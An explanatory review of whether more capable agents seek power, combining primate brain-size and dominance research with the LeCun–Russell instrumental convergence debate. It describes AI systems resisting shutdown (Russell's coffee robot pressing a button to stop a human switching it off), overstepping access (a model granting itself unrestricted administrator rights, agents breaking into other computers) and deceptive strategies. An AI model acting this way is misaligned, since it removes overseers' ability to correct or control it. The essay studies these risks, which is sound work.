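# Do more capable learning agents seek dominance or power? Evidence from animals, theory and multi-agent AI training

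## The question, the rival claims and the terms

Biologists, psychologists and computer scientists have all asked whether cleverer agents are more inclined to seek rank, dominance or power. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as an ape, a person or a computer program. Biologists compare species by brain size and record which animals yield to others in a group. Psychologists compare people's test scores with their ambitions and social standing. Computer scientists train programs together in simulated worlds and count how often they attack, hoard or share.

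The answer matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers keep making AI systems more capable and now run many of them side by side, with access to computers. If greater ability is enough to make a system seek power, every gain in ability adds danger; otherwise, the danger comes from the goals and rewards people give these systems and the competition they place them in.

### Five claims from 2019

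The best-known case against a link comes from the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. They made it in September 2019 in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Their short article runs together five claims that need different kinds of evidence:

1. Intelligence supplies means and not goals. It "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do".
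2. Animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured them, and the impulse to dominate grew out of those instincts. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have neither.
3. Some very clever animals do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans, which live mostly alone, do not seek it either.
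4. Dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Male elephants and male orangutans fight over females.
5. Among humans, the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

The claim about means and goals is close to a definition, and few people dispute it. Zador and LeCun granted that intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors. This is close to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that primates became intelligent by competing with one another. But they denied that intelligence creates the urge to dominate. That leaves open whether an intelligent agent with a different goal would find power useful.

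The claim about natural selection is incomplete, because showing that evolution can produce a survival instinct does not show that only evolution can. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) goes further and disputes the premise that AIs are not subject to natural selection. It argues that developers compete, some AI agents spread while others disappear, and this process can favour selfish traits that no engineer intended.

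The elephant example is stronger evidence than it seems. Males and females of the same species presumably differ little in intelligence yet behave very differently, so something other than intelligence must account for the difference. But Zador and LeCun themselves said that males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Hormones and the benefits of fighting both differ between the sexes, so the comparison can't show which of them matters.

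The smartest humans are so few that even if ability raised ambition somewhat, most people who sought power would still come from the rest of the population. A test of whether ability raises ambition needs to measure the correlation between them across the whole range of ability, and to separate wanting power from getting it.

### The reply, and LeCun's answer

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and several prominent researchers then argued about it. A transcript survives as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some instrumental goals, including power, serve a wide range of final goals. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else.

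Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human will do so with probability *p*, leaving the button alone is worth 1 − *p* on average and pressing it is worth 1. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button for any *p* above zero. The robot needs no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power to choose this plan. Turner, Smith and colleagues soon turned the general idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

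LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only if brilliant engineers gave their machines moronic objectives. He wrote that a robot told to fetch coffee would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. Designers would also include safeguard terms in the objective and be able to add more later. He added that a rogue machine would be physically vulnerable, and that a second machine built solely to stop it would win if the two had similar computing resources. He compared the worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes.

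In the coffee example, a brake is a penalty, *c*, for pressing the button. Pressing is now worth 1 − *c*, and the robot presses only if *p* is greater than *c*. Zador objected in the same thread that attacking humans is risky because they retaliate, so it is seldom the best plan. That risk amounts to a penalty that the designer does not have to add. Both points are sound, but a designer can penalise only the harms that he or she thinks of. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective. Russell said that Facebook had put the wrong objective, maximising clicks, into a very powerful system. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and he thought the episode unremarkable because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them.

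Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, tried to sum up the disagreement by suggesting that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of fixing mismatched objectives, while Russell thought the stakes were too high to accept those odds.

Much of this concerns whether humans could stop a power-seeking machine, not whether the machine would seek power. On the second question, LeCun had one direct argument, that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". His evidence was that orangutans are clever and solitary and show little dominance behaviour. This is weak evidence, because an animal that lives alone has little to gain from outranking others, so a purely instrumental reasoner in its position would not seek dominance either. LeCun also wrote that laws give people an instrumental reason not to steal, so he cannot have thought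 such goals negligible.

One of LeCun's premises no longer holds. In 2019 he could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because systems learned in advance and then carried out a fixed task. By 2026 AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers, and LeCun had changed his defence. In an interview with Forlini (2026), published as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blamed leaky test environments and bad design and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Russell could accept all of this, because the coffee robot in his own argument also does exactly what its designers asked.

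The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful objection to Russell's side. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that the standard statement of the thesis joins with the word "implying". The first is that power would help agents with many different goals, and the second is that such agents are likely to pursue it. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that pursuing some power is a long way from pursuing enough of it to disempower humanity. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and argues that the concept may be too murky to have predicted anything. Thorstad's distinction seems more useful, because experiments can address how often agents of different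 ability pursue power when it would help them.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

Suppose that abler agents do turn out to seek power more. There are at least three reasons why they might.

The motive explanation holds that becoming more intelligent gives an agent a desire for power, whatever its surroundings. Zador and LeCun attacked this view, and Russell did not defend it. Evidence for it would be two agents with the same rewards and history but different ability, where the more capable one sought more power even though power gained it nothing. LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee suggests a simple version of this test, which is to check whether an agent gives up its power once the task is done.

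The incentive explanation is that some situations already reward power, and more capable agents are better at finding and collecting that reward, even without a new desire for power. If this is right, agents should seek power less when the reward for it falls. Unlike a motive for power, this explanation also predicts that the most capable agents will share the most where sharing is rewarded most.

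Competition might instead produce both capability and power-seeking. Over many generations or rounds of training, it may favor agents that are more capable and also agents that seek power, so the two traits appear together without either causing the other. A test of this claim would compare equally capable agents, some trained in competition and some not, in settings where power brings no benefit. If only the agents trained in competition still seek power, then selection or training produced the tendency.

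The motive and incentive explanations can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a study raises ability but keeps the rewards fixed, in a setting where power helps to earn them, both explanations predict more power-seeking. A means can also become something like an end. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which a program earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each. Boxes outnumbered keys during training. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the program went on collecting keys that it could no longer use. Anyone who saw only the test would conclude that it valued keys for themselves, and would not know that keys had been scarce and useful during training. Agents could likewise keep seeking power after it stops being useful. Thorstad doubts that systems trained on most of human knowledge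 would make such a crude mistake, and he notes that many of the known examples involve very simple programs.

Conversely, a reward that favours power does not guarantee a power-seeking agent. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) points out that an agent may not learn to maximise the reward it was trained on.

### Dominance, rank, prestige and power

In everyday speech a dominant person is a forceful one, and psychologists have historically treated dominance as a personality trait. In ethology, the study of animal behaviour, dominance is a lasting pattern between two animals in their contests over resources. *Assertive, trainable and older dogs are perceived as more dominant* compares the two uses and explains that, in the ethological sense, one animal is dominant when it consistently wins contests with another, which yields by default instead of escalating.

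A group's dominance hierarchy is the set of all its dominance relationships, and an individual's rank is its position in that hierarchy. *DomArchive*, which collects a century of dominance records, explains that researchers infer rank from records of who threatened and who submitted. A hierarchy is linear if it contains no cycles, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

An animal or a program can get more than others without dominating them. *The centennial of the pecking order* recounts how mid-twentieth-century primatologists often measured dominance by access to food or mates, then found that aggression, mating and feeding were often only weakly related. Likewise, a program may gather the most resources in a simulated world without ever making a rival yield. Zador and LeCun wrote about a drive, which belongs to an individual, whereas most animal data record rank, which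 depends on everyone else in the group. An animal may rank high simply because it is large, old or the daughter of a high-ranking mother.

People can also gain rank through prestige, which is status that others grant freely, usually for skill or knowledge, rather than out of fear. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished prestige from dominance and thought that only humans had it. In their account, as summarised in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, people defer to a skilled person so that they can stay close and learn. According to *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, dominance and prestige are largely independent, and both are effective ways to gain status. If intelligent people rise mainly through prestige, a correlation between intelligence and rank does not show whether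 they wish to dominate.

Power is broader than any of these. It is the ability to achieve many different goals, including by controlling resources or other agents. An agent can have power without rank, as a wealthy hermit does. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses nearly this definition and illustrates it with the saying that money is power.

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power beyond what the assigned task requires. Capability is how well an agent achieves goals across tasks. Researchers measure it by brain size, test scores, the size of an artificial neural network or extra training in reasoning, but these measures are far from interchangeable. Propensity is how often an agent does something when it could. For example, an agent may be able to seize a server but never do it.

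The phrase "beyond what the task calls for" is sometimes hard to apply. For example, a program that must analyse an enormous file might take most of a shared computer's memory and slow down everyone else's work. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a test of AI models working as system administrators, sets the minimum resources and permissions that each task needs and counts only the excess. Under this rule, the program's memory use doesn't count if the file really requires it, but does if the program takes three times as much as it needs or keeps the memory afterwards. A clearer example from the paper is a model that is asked to create a read-only account for an auditor and does so, but also gives itself unrestricted administrator rights.

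The rule works less well when nobody knows the minimum in advance. A prudent engineer keeps a safety margin, and Azarm and colleagues had to revise the instructions for their AI judges because the judges were too quick to call extra actions power-seeking. An open-ended task, such as making as much money as possible, has no minimum, so nearly any acquisition serves it. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of AI agents, draws the line at short-term survival. It classes an attack on a neighbour as self-preservation if the attacker needs the resources to stay alive, and as power-seeking if the attacker already has plenty. An agent that stores a month's supplies because its task lasts a month is seeking power under the survival rule but not under the task rule, so rates from studies with different baselines can't be compared directly.

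### How programs learn, alone and together

Many of the AI experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward. It starts by acting mostly at random, and actions that lead to a higher total reward become more likely. Over thousands or millions of steps, the program settles into a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Nobody tells the program how to earn the reward, so one rewarded only for collecting food may learn to hit rivals if that gets it more food.

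Rewards that come later usually count for less. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The agent values a stream of rewards *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂, … at *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value when γ is 0.99, but almost none when γ is 0.9. This matters a good deal for power, because gaining power generally means giving up something now to have more options later, and a short-sighted agent, one with a low γ, will not find that worthwhile.

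The discount factor also qualifies Russell's coffee example. Suppose that pressing the button delays the coffee by one step. Pressing is then worth γ, compared with 1 − *p* for carrying on, where *p* is the chance of being switched off (leaving out the discount for the rest of the trip, which is the same either way). With γ at 0.99, the robot presses the button only if *p* is above 1%. Russell's "however small" therefore holds when pressing has no drawback, but even a small drawback can outweigh a small enough risk of being switched off.

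In multi-agent training, several agents act in one environment, and each one's reward depends on what the others do. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used a common and simple version. Each agent learned independently and treated the other as part of the environment, which changed as the other learned. Neither reasoned about how the other learned. Such an agent can become aggressive without any concept of rank or of the other agent's goals.

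### Three games

Researchers often describe conflicts between two agents with a table of payoffs. Each agent either cooperates or defects, so each can receive one of four payoffs. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff.

Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma if mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection (R > P), more than being exploited (R > S), and more than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2R > T + S), but players still have a reason to defect. That reason may be greed, because exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with them (T > R), or fear, because mutual defection pays more than being exploited (P > S). Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

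| Chicken | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Stag Hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, greed and fear both give players a reason to defect. Whatever the other player does, a player scores one point more by defecting, so two self-interested players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

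In the Stag Hunt, the only motive to defect is fear that the other player will defect. Two hunters who trust each other bring down a stag, but one who doubts the other hunts smaller game alone. It would be a mistake to count this caution as a bid for dominance.

In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and greed is the only motive for defecting, which here means refusing to give way. The worst result comes when neither gives way, so each player does best to yield if the other defects and to defect if the other yields. Some papers, including *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), use the name Snowdrift for the same ordering of payoffs. If two agents play repeatedly and the same one always gives way, they have something very like a dominance relationship.

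An agent that gets better at recognising cooperative partners will exploit them more in Chicken and help them more in the Stag Hunt, even if its goals stay the same. Let *q* be the probability that the other player cooperates. In Chicken, defecting has an expected payoff of 4*q* and cooperating 1 + 2*q*, so defecting is better when *q* is above one half. In the Stag Hunt these payoffs are swapped, so cooperating is better when *q* is above one half.

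## The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis and the evidence from brain size

Biologists have tested the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis mainly by comparing brains across species. Brain size is a rough measure of capability, but researchers have measured it in far more species than they have tested in laboratories. A few of the comparisons directly concern rank.

### From lemurs to chimpanzee politics

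In 1966 the primatologist Alison Jolly reported that lemurs handled objects much less skilfully than monkeys but had social skills that were about as good. If social skill came first, then social life was a likelier source of primate intelligence than foraging. This conflicted with the view of most researchers at the time, who assumed that primates had become intelligent by solving practical problems, above all finding food.

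The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey generalised the point in a 1976 essay, *The Social Function of the Intellect*. Apes solve laboratory puzzles much harder than anything they seem to face in finding food. Humphrey suggested that the difficult part of an ape's life is dealing with other apes, since rivals, unlike fruit trees, change what they do in response to its behaviour.

Frans de Waal described the best-known case in *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), his account of a colony at Arnhem in the Netherlands. An ageing male, Yeroen, lost the top position to a stronger male, Luit. Yeroen could not win it back alone, so he supported a younger male, Nikkie, who then displaced Luit. Yeroen regained much of his influence, though never the top rank.

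Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected this line of work in the 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*. The title is a little misleading, because the hypothesis is not about Machiavellianism, the personality trait of cold manipulativeness, and the behaviour it covers includes making friends and making up after fights. Shirley Strum, Deborah Forster and Edwin Hutchins argued in 1997 that the name was a mistake for this reason. Many researchers now prefer the term "social brain hypothesis".

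### Why the argument does not run backwards

The hypothesis is that brains grew through natural selection because animals in groups compete with each other and also need each other, so those that managed their relationships better left more offspring. *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (Dunbar, 1998) points out that the benefit must have been large, because brains use a lot of energy. The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy.

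The hypothesis is therefore that social life caused intelligence to evolve. It does not follow that intelligence makes an animal want rank. Predators may have selected for speed in gazelles, but a faster gazelle would not be more afraid of lions. Hens have a pecking order, so striving for rank evidently does not require a primate's brain. The skills that selection favoured in primates also included avoiding stronger animals and finding allies against them, which are useful even to an animal with no prospect of high rank.

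Comparing species can show whether the expected association between intelligence and striving for rank exists. Even if it did, the comparison couldn't separate the motive explanation from the competition explanation, because species with different brains also have different histories, diets and mating systems.

### Neocortex and group size

Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist, did most to make the hypothesis measurable. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), he reported that primates with a relatively large neocortex live in larger groups, and that he found no such relationship between neocortex size and ecological variables. The neocortex is the outer part of the brain, which biologists associate with reasoning, and it makes up 50% to 80% of a primate's brain. Dunbar reasoned that the capacity of an animal's neocortex limits how many relationships it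 can keep track of, and therefore the size of its group.

Dunbar's 1998 article gives the fullest version of the test. It uses the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Related species are alike partly because they inherited the same traits, so counting each one as a separate case exaggerates the evidence. Dunbar therefore compared the differences between neighbouring branches of the family tree, a method called independent contrasts. Across 24 species of monkeys and apes, including humans, differences in neocortex ratio accounted for about 40% of the variation in differences in group size (*r*² = 0.395). The slope was 3.8 on logarithmic scales, so a ratio 10% higher went with a group about 44% larger.

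This was a strong result for a small sample, but Dunbar had tested nine measures of brain size, and the ratio was the only one that predicted group size significantly. Picking the best of nine measures tends to overstate how well it predicts. He also conceded that group size is a crude measure of social complexity. It doesn't measure dominance, since a large group may have a strict or a loose hierarchy.

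### Diet or social life?

In 2017 two larger studies challenged even the link with group size. In one, *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham used data on more than 140 species. Earlier work had used at most 43, according to DeCasien in Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*. After adjusting for body size and ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Several measures of social life, including group size and mating system, did not predict brain size. Fruit could matter because it is scattered and soon gone, which makes memory useful for finding it, or because it provides more energy for growing a brain.

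In the other study, *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, Powell, Isler and Barton ran the same analysis on two datasets of about a hundred species each. The size of an animal's home range, the area it lives in, appeared in all seven best-fitting models, and group size appeared in two. But the results were unstable. When they made the two datasets cover the same species and use the same brain measurements, diet predicted brain size in one and home range in the other. When they kept only the species in the 1981 collection of brain measurements that Dunbar had used, group size returned to the best model for both. So Dunbar's finding depends a good deal on which species are in the sample.

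The dispute is also over a small part of the variation in brain size. Body size alone explained 77% of the variation in one of the two datasets and 73% in the other. Adding home range, group size, diet, activity by day or night, and life in trees or on the ground raised these figures only to 80% and 75%.

Defenders of the social brain hypothesis replied that the critics had measured something else. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, pooled 44 published analyses. Sociality and cooperation were consistently associated with neocortex size and absolute brain size, whereas diet was associated with brain size relative to body size. Each side may therefore be right about the measure it used. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) argues that whole-brain size is too crude a measure and that researchers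 should compare particular regions.

*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud et al., 2022) gave a mixed answer, finding that mating system matters for brain size but group size hardly does. It used a different method, which allows for the possibility that a species' brain has not yet adapted to a recent change in its way of life. Across 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body size did not. Because body size explains about 80%, this is roughly 6% of the total. Moving from a system in which a male's range overlaps those of several females to one in which both sexes have several mates predicted a threefold increase in relative brain size over the 73 million years of the family tree. Switching to a diet of leaves predicted a decrease of almost half, though the standard error was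 nearly as large as the effect. Doubling group size predicted a brain 2.7% smaller.

Studies disagree on whether the mating systems with the fiercest male competition also have the largest brains. Grabowski and colleagues found that, among monkeys and apes that do not live on leaves, brain growth was fastest in species where one male holds a harem. When they left diet out of the model, the pattern reversed. They note that earlier work had reported the largest brains either in monogamous species, where a male has few rivals to outrank, or in species with several males and females.

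Dunbar's newer results are weaker than his early ones. In *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution*, a simple regression on neocortex size relative to the whole brain explained 9.6% of the variation in group size. He argues that a single line is the wrong model because primates fall into four grades, with average groups of about 35, 17, 9 and 3 animals. He may be right, but he sorted species into grades by how far their group sizes lay from the line, which partly guaranteed that the grades would differ in group size. In July 2026, he proposed something closer to a compromise in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*. He argued that brains grew in species that used large groups as protection against predators, but could grow much only if the species also ate more fruit.

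If that is correct, the first reason for large groups was protection from predators such as leopards, and rivalry within the group was one of the drawbacks. Almost all of this evidence is correlational, as Dunbar and Susanne Shultz acknowledge in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, so it doesn't show that social life caused brains to grow. In carnivores, social life and brain size may not be linked. *Why big brains?*, a 2021 comparison, found that brain size correlated with both ecological and social factors in primates but only with ecological factors in carnivores.

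### Where rank brings fewer matings

In a 1998 study from the social-brain school, Boguslaw Pawlowski, Catherine Lowen and Dunbar found that high-ranking males have less of a mating advantage in species with a larger neocortex.

The study covered 11 species in which males mate with several females: a capuchin, a langur, the vervet monkey, four macaques, three baboons and the chimpanzee. For each species, it used the correlation between a male's rank and his mating success. A correlation of 1 means that males mate exactly in order of rank, and 0 means that rank doesn't predict who mates. The study then compared this correlation with neocortex size, again using contrasts between related species, and found that it was weaker in species with a larger neocortex.

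The number of males alone could have produced this result. One male can keep a fertile female from three rivals more easily than from twenty, and species with a large neocortex may live in larger groups. Pawlowski and colleagues therefore analysed groups with 4 to 8 males separately from groups with 9 to 30. The negative relationship was statistically significant in both.

Dunbar attributes the finding to the social skills of lower-ranking males. In species with a larger neocortex, these males may be better at forming coalitions and winning over females, so the strongest male can't keep them away from females by force alone. The correlation doesn't show that this explanation is right. The eleven species also give at most ten independent comparisons, and seven of the species are macaques or baboons. Even so, the result is evidence against the common assumption that intelligence mainly benefits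 high-ranking animals.

Coalitions can overthrow dominant animals as well as install them. Yeroen helped to overthrow one dominant male and install another, and he gained both times. Many coalitions are also defensive. Dunbar found that primates with a larger neocortex have larger grooming cliques, the circles of animals that groom and support each other, and he thinks these cliques mainly serve to limit harassment from the rest of the group. If so, even an animal that wants only to eat undisturbed has reason to form one.

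The Pawlowski study measured what males gain from rank, but not how much they want it. The incentive explanation predicts that where rank brings fewer matings, clever males will put less effort into gaining it and more into allies and courtship. A male that wanted rank for its own sake would keep fighting for it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record both how hard males of each species fight for rank and how much they gain from it.

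### Deception

An animal can also get around a stronger rival by deceiving it. Byrne and Whiten defined tactical deception as using ordinary behaviour in a way that another animal is likely to misread, to the deceiver's advantage. They asked primatologists to report every case they had seen. After adjusting for how much each species had been studied, they reported in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* that baboons and especially chimpanzees deceived unusually often. They found no cases among lemurs and their close relatives.

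Byrne and Nadia Corp then compared 18 species in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). After adjusting for how long people had watched each species, they found that species with a larger neocortex deceived more. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect. This is probably the clearest sign in the brain-size literature that cleverer species are more manipulative.

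However, manipulative animals are not necessarily dominant. Brandon Wheeler put bananas on platforms for tufted capuchin monkeys and recorded the alarm calls they made when there was no predator. Low-ranking monkeys made nearly all of these false calls, often within two metres of the food. When the dominant monkeys ran off, the caller stayed to eat.

The targets of deception can learn too, which makes deception an arms race. In one experiment, a chimpanzee called Belle knew where food was hidden, and a dominant male called Rock kept taking it from her. She began to sit on the food until he had moved away, but Rock learned to push her aside and look underneath. She then waited farther off until he looked elsewhere, and he learned to stroll away as if he had lost interest and spin round when she reached for the food. Listeners can also be too suspicious. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver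 Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, another study of capuchins, explains that a good deal of false signalling can persist when responding to a false signal does little harm (a capuchin loses a banana) and ignoring a true one is very dangerous (it may die).

### Two models of an arms race

Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose built the best-known mathematical model of the whole process in *The Dynamics of Machiavellian Intelligence* (2006). In their model, genes determine how well a brain learns and how many social strategies it can hold. Males invent strategies or copy them from others, and those with better strategies win more mates, but larger brains reduce survival. Intelligence changes little for a long time because strategies die with their inventors. Once brains are good enough to copy strategies, strategies accumulate. This makes better brains more useful, so brains improve and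 even more strategies accumulate. This feedback raises intelligence for some 10,000 to 20,000 generations, until the survival disadvantage of large brains stops it.

Gavrilets and Vose assumed that males compete for mates and that cleverness helps them win. In their model, this competition can produce intelligence quickly. Because every male in the model competes however clever he is, it can't show that intelligence makes males more competitive.

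*Endocranial volume is variable and heritable, but not related to fitness* reports that individuals with larger brains did not leave more offspring in one free-ranging primate population. This result is compatible with the model if the runaway has ended, because the disadvantages of a larger brain would then cancel its benefits, and we would expect no relationship between brain size and number of offspring.

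Cunning can also spread without any contest for mates. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, modelled a very large population of animals that meet in random pairs. Helping costs the helper *c* and gives the partner *b*. There are three fixed types:

- Conditional cooperators help partners who help, and try to refuse everyone else.
- Honest defectors never help and do not hide it.
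- Tactical deceivers never help either, but pay a cost *d* to conceal this.

Cooperators mistakenly help an honest defector in a share *s* of meetings, and they fail to recognise a deceiver with probability *q*. They therefore help a deceiver in a share *q* + *s* − *qs* of meetings. In a population of cooperators, each earns *b* − *c* per round, and a lone deceiver earns *b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d*. Deceivers spread if they earn more than cooperators.

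Suppose *b* is 1.5, *c* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.2. Cooperators earn 1 per round. A deceiver who goes unrecognised 80% of the time receives help in 84% of meetings and earns 1.26 − *d*, so deception spreads if *d* is less than 0.26. A deceiver who goes unrecognised only half the time earns at most 0.9, so deception can't spread even if *d* is zero.

If deceivers become too common, few cooperators remain to be deceived, and honest defectors take over because they don't bear the cost of deception. McNally and Jackson found that deception lasts only if it works less well as it becomes more common, for instance because cooperators learn to recognise a trick they meet often. They represented this by setting *q* equal to the share of the population that does not deceive. With the same numbers and a cost of deception of 0.1, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Both earn 0.35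 per round, while an honest defector who joined them would earn 0.15.

The deceivers in this model are free-riders who do well because others cooperate. No animal in it gains rank or makes another yield. The model therefore predicts more deception in species that cooperate in more ways. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 primate species, scoring each from 0 to 3 by whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps to rear others' young. Each additional form of cooperation raised the logarithm of the deception measure by 0.96 (standard error 0.34) in free-ranging animals, and by 0.72 (standard error 0.23) when captive animals were included. Neocortex ratio had no significant effect in either case.

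That seems to contradict Byrne and Corp, but the evidence is too weak to show that the neocortex is irrelevant. Its estimated effect in free-ranging animals was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.63, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. Almost all the records of deception are anecdotes. One of the three forms of cooperation is forming coalitions, which animals often do to fight other members of the group, so a high score for cooperation may partly reflect competition.

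### The case for cooperation

Some psychologists think cooperation shaped human intelligence in more ways than by creating opportunities to cheat. In 2007, Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello set out this view as the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, named after Lev Vygotsky, the Soviet psychologist who argued that children learn to think through shared activity with others. Moll and Tomasello accept that competition drove the evolution of primate intelligence in general, but argue that the abilities that set humans apart came from cooperation, particularly from shared intentionality, the ability to form a goal together and to know that both parties hold it.

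Moll and Tomasello's main evidence comes from comparing apes with young children. Chimpanzees are good at working out what a competitor sees or wants. But in experiments where an adult partner stopped in the middle of a joint game, young children tried to draw the partner back in, and chimpanzees did not. If Moll and Tomasello are right, the largest increase in primate intelligence came with a greater readiness to share goals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence by itself makes animals domineering. The increase did not necessarily make humans peaceful, since a group that cooperates well can also fight other groups well.

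Evidence from brain size is harder to find for this view, because shared intentionality is supposed to be nearly unique to humans. *Cooperation and the social brain hypothesis in primate social networks* (MacLaren, Meng and colleagues, 2024) looks for a more general link between cooperation and brain size. It uses records of which animals groom or touch each other to calculate how easily cooperation would spread through each network. Natural selection favours helping if the benefit to the recipient, divided by the cost to the helper, exceeds a threshold. This threshold ranged from about 2 in long-tailed macaques to 34 in Campbell's monkeys.

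Across 17 species, those with larger brains tended to have networks with lower thresholds, where cooperation spreads more easily. But the thresholds come from theory, and nobody observed whether animals in low-threshold networks helped each other more. MacLaren and colleagues did not adjust for ancestry, and they discarded 13 of their 67 candidate networks because the theory predicted that spite would evolve there. In their data, chimpanzees and bonobos have the same neocortex ratio, 3.22, but the chimpanzee network had a threshold of 11.4 and the bonobo network 5.0. Although each threshold comes from a single group, a difference in neocortex ratio cannot explain the gap.

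## Rank in primates and other social mammals

If intelligence made animals strive for rank, more intelligent species should tend to have stricter hierarchies, and closely related species of similar intelligence should have similarly strict ones. Testing either prediction requires a measure of how strict a hierarchy is.

### How to measure a hierarchy

Researchers first arrange the record of threats and submissions in a table of wins and losses. From it they calculate each animal's rank and how linear and steep the hierarchy is. On the usual index of linearity, a hierarchy with no ties or cycles scores 1, and a group in which every animal dominates the same number of others scores 0. Steepness is how reliably the higher-ranked of two animals wins.

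Suppose that A outranks B and C, and B outranks C. Give each animal a score equal to the sum of its winning shares against the other two. If the higher-ranked animal wins every fight, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. If it wins only 60% of fights, they are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Steepness is the drop in score from one rank to the next, so it is 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, although both hierarchies are perfectly linear. (Standard methods also give extra credit for beating successful opponents, which makes no difference in this example.)

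In *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups*, Spicher, Huchard and Lukas (2026) collected 156 tables of wins and losses from 38 primate species and found that the estimated steepness of the hierarchy rose with the number of fights recorded. When they halved every entry in eight chimpanzee tables, which left each animal's share of wins unchanged, the estimated steepness fell in seven. A species may therefore look egalitarian partly because observers recorded few fights.

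High-ranking animals also don't necessarily benefit much from their rank in a steep hierarchy, because a subordinate that loses every fight can still feed when the dominant animal is elsewhere. In *Relationship between dominance hierarchy steepness and rank-relatedness of benefits in primates*, Huang, Arlet and colleagues (2024) compared 27 species and found that steepness did not predict how much more food, mating or surviving offspring high-ranking animals had.

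### Strict hierarchies without large brains

Subject to those cautions, the averages do not suggest that the most intelligent primates are the most hierarchical. In the tables Spicher and colleagues collected, mean steepness was 0.76 in apes, 0.80 in American monkeys and 0.84 in African and Asian monkeys. The apes' lower figure may not reflect a real difference, because the ranges overlap heavily and the data cover only four ape species.

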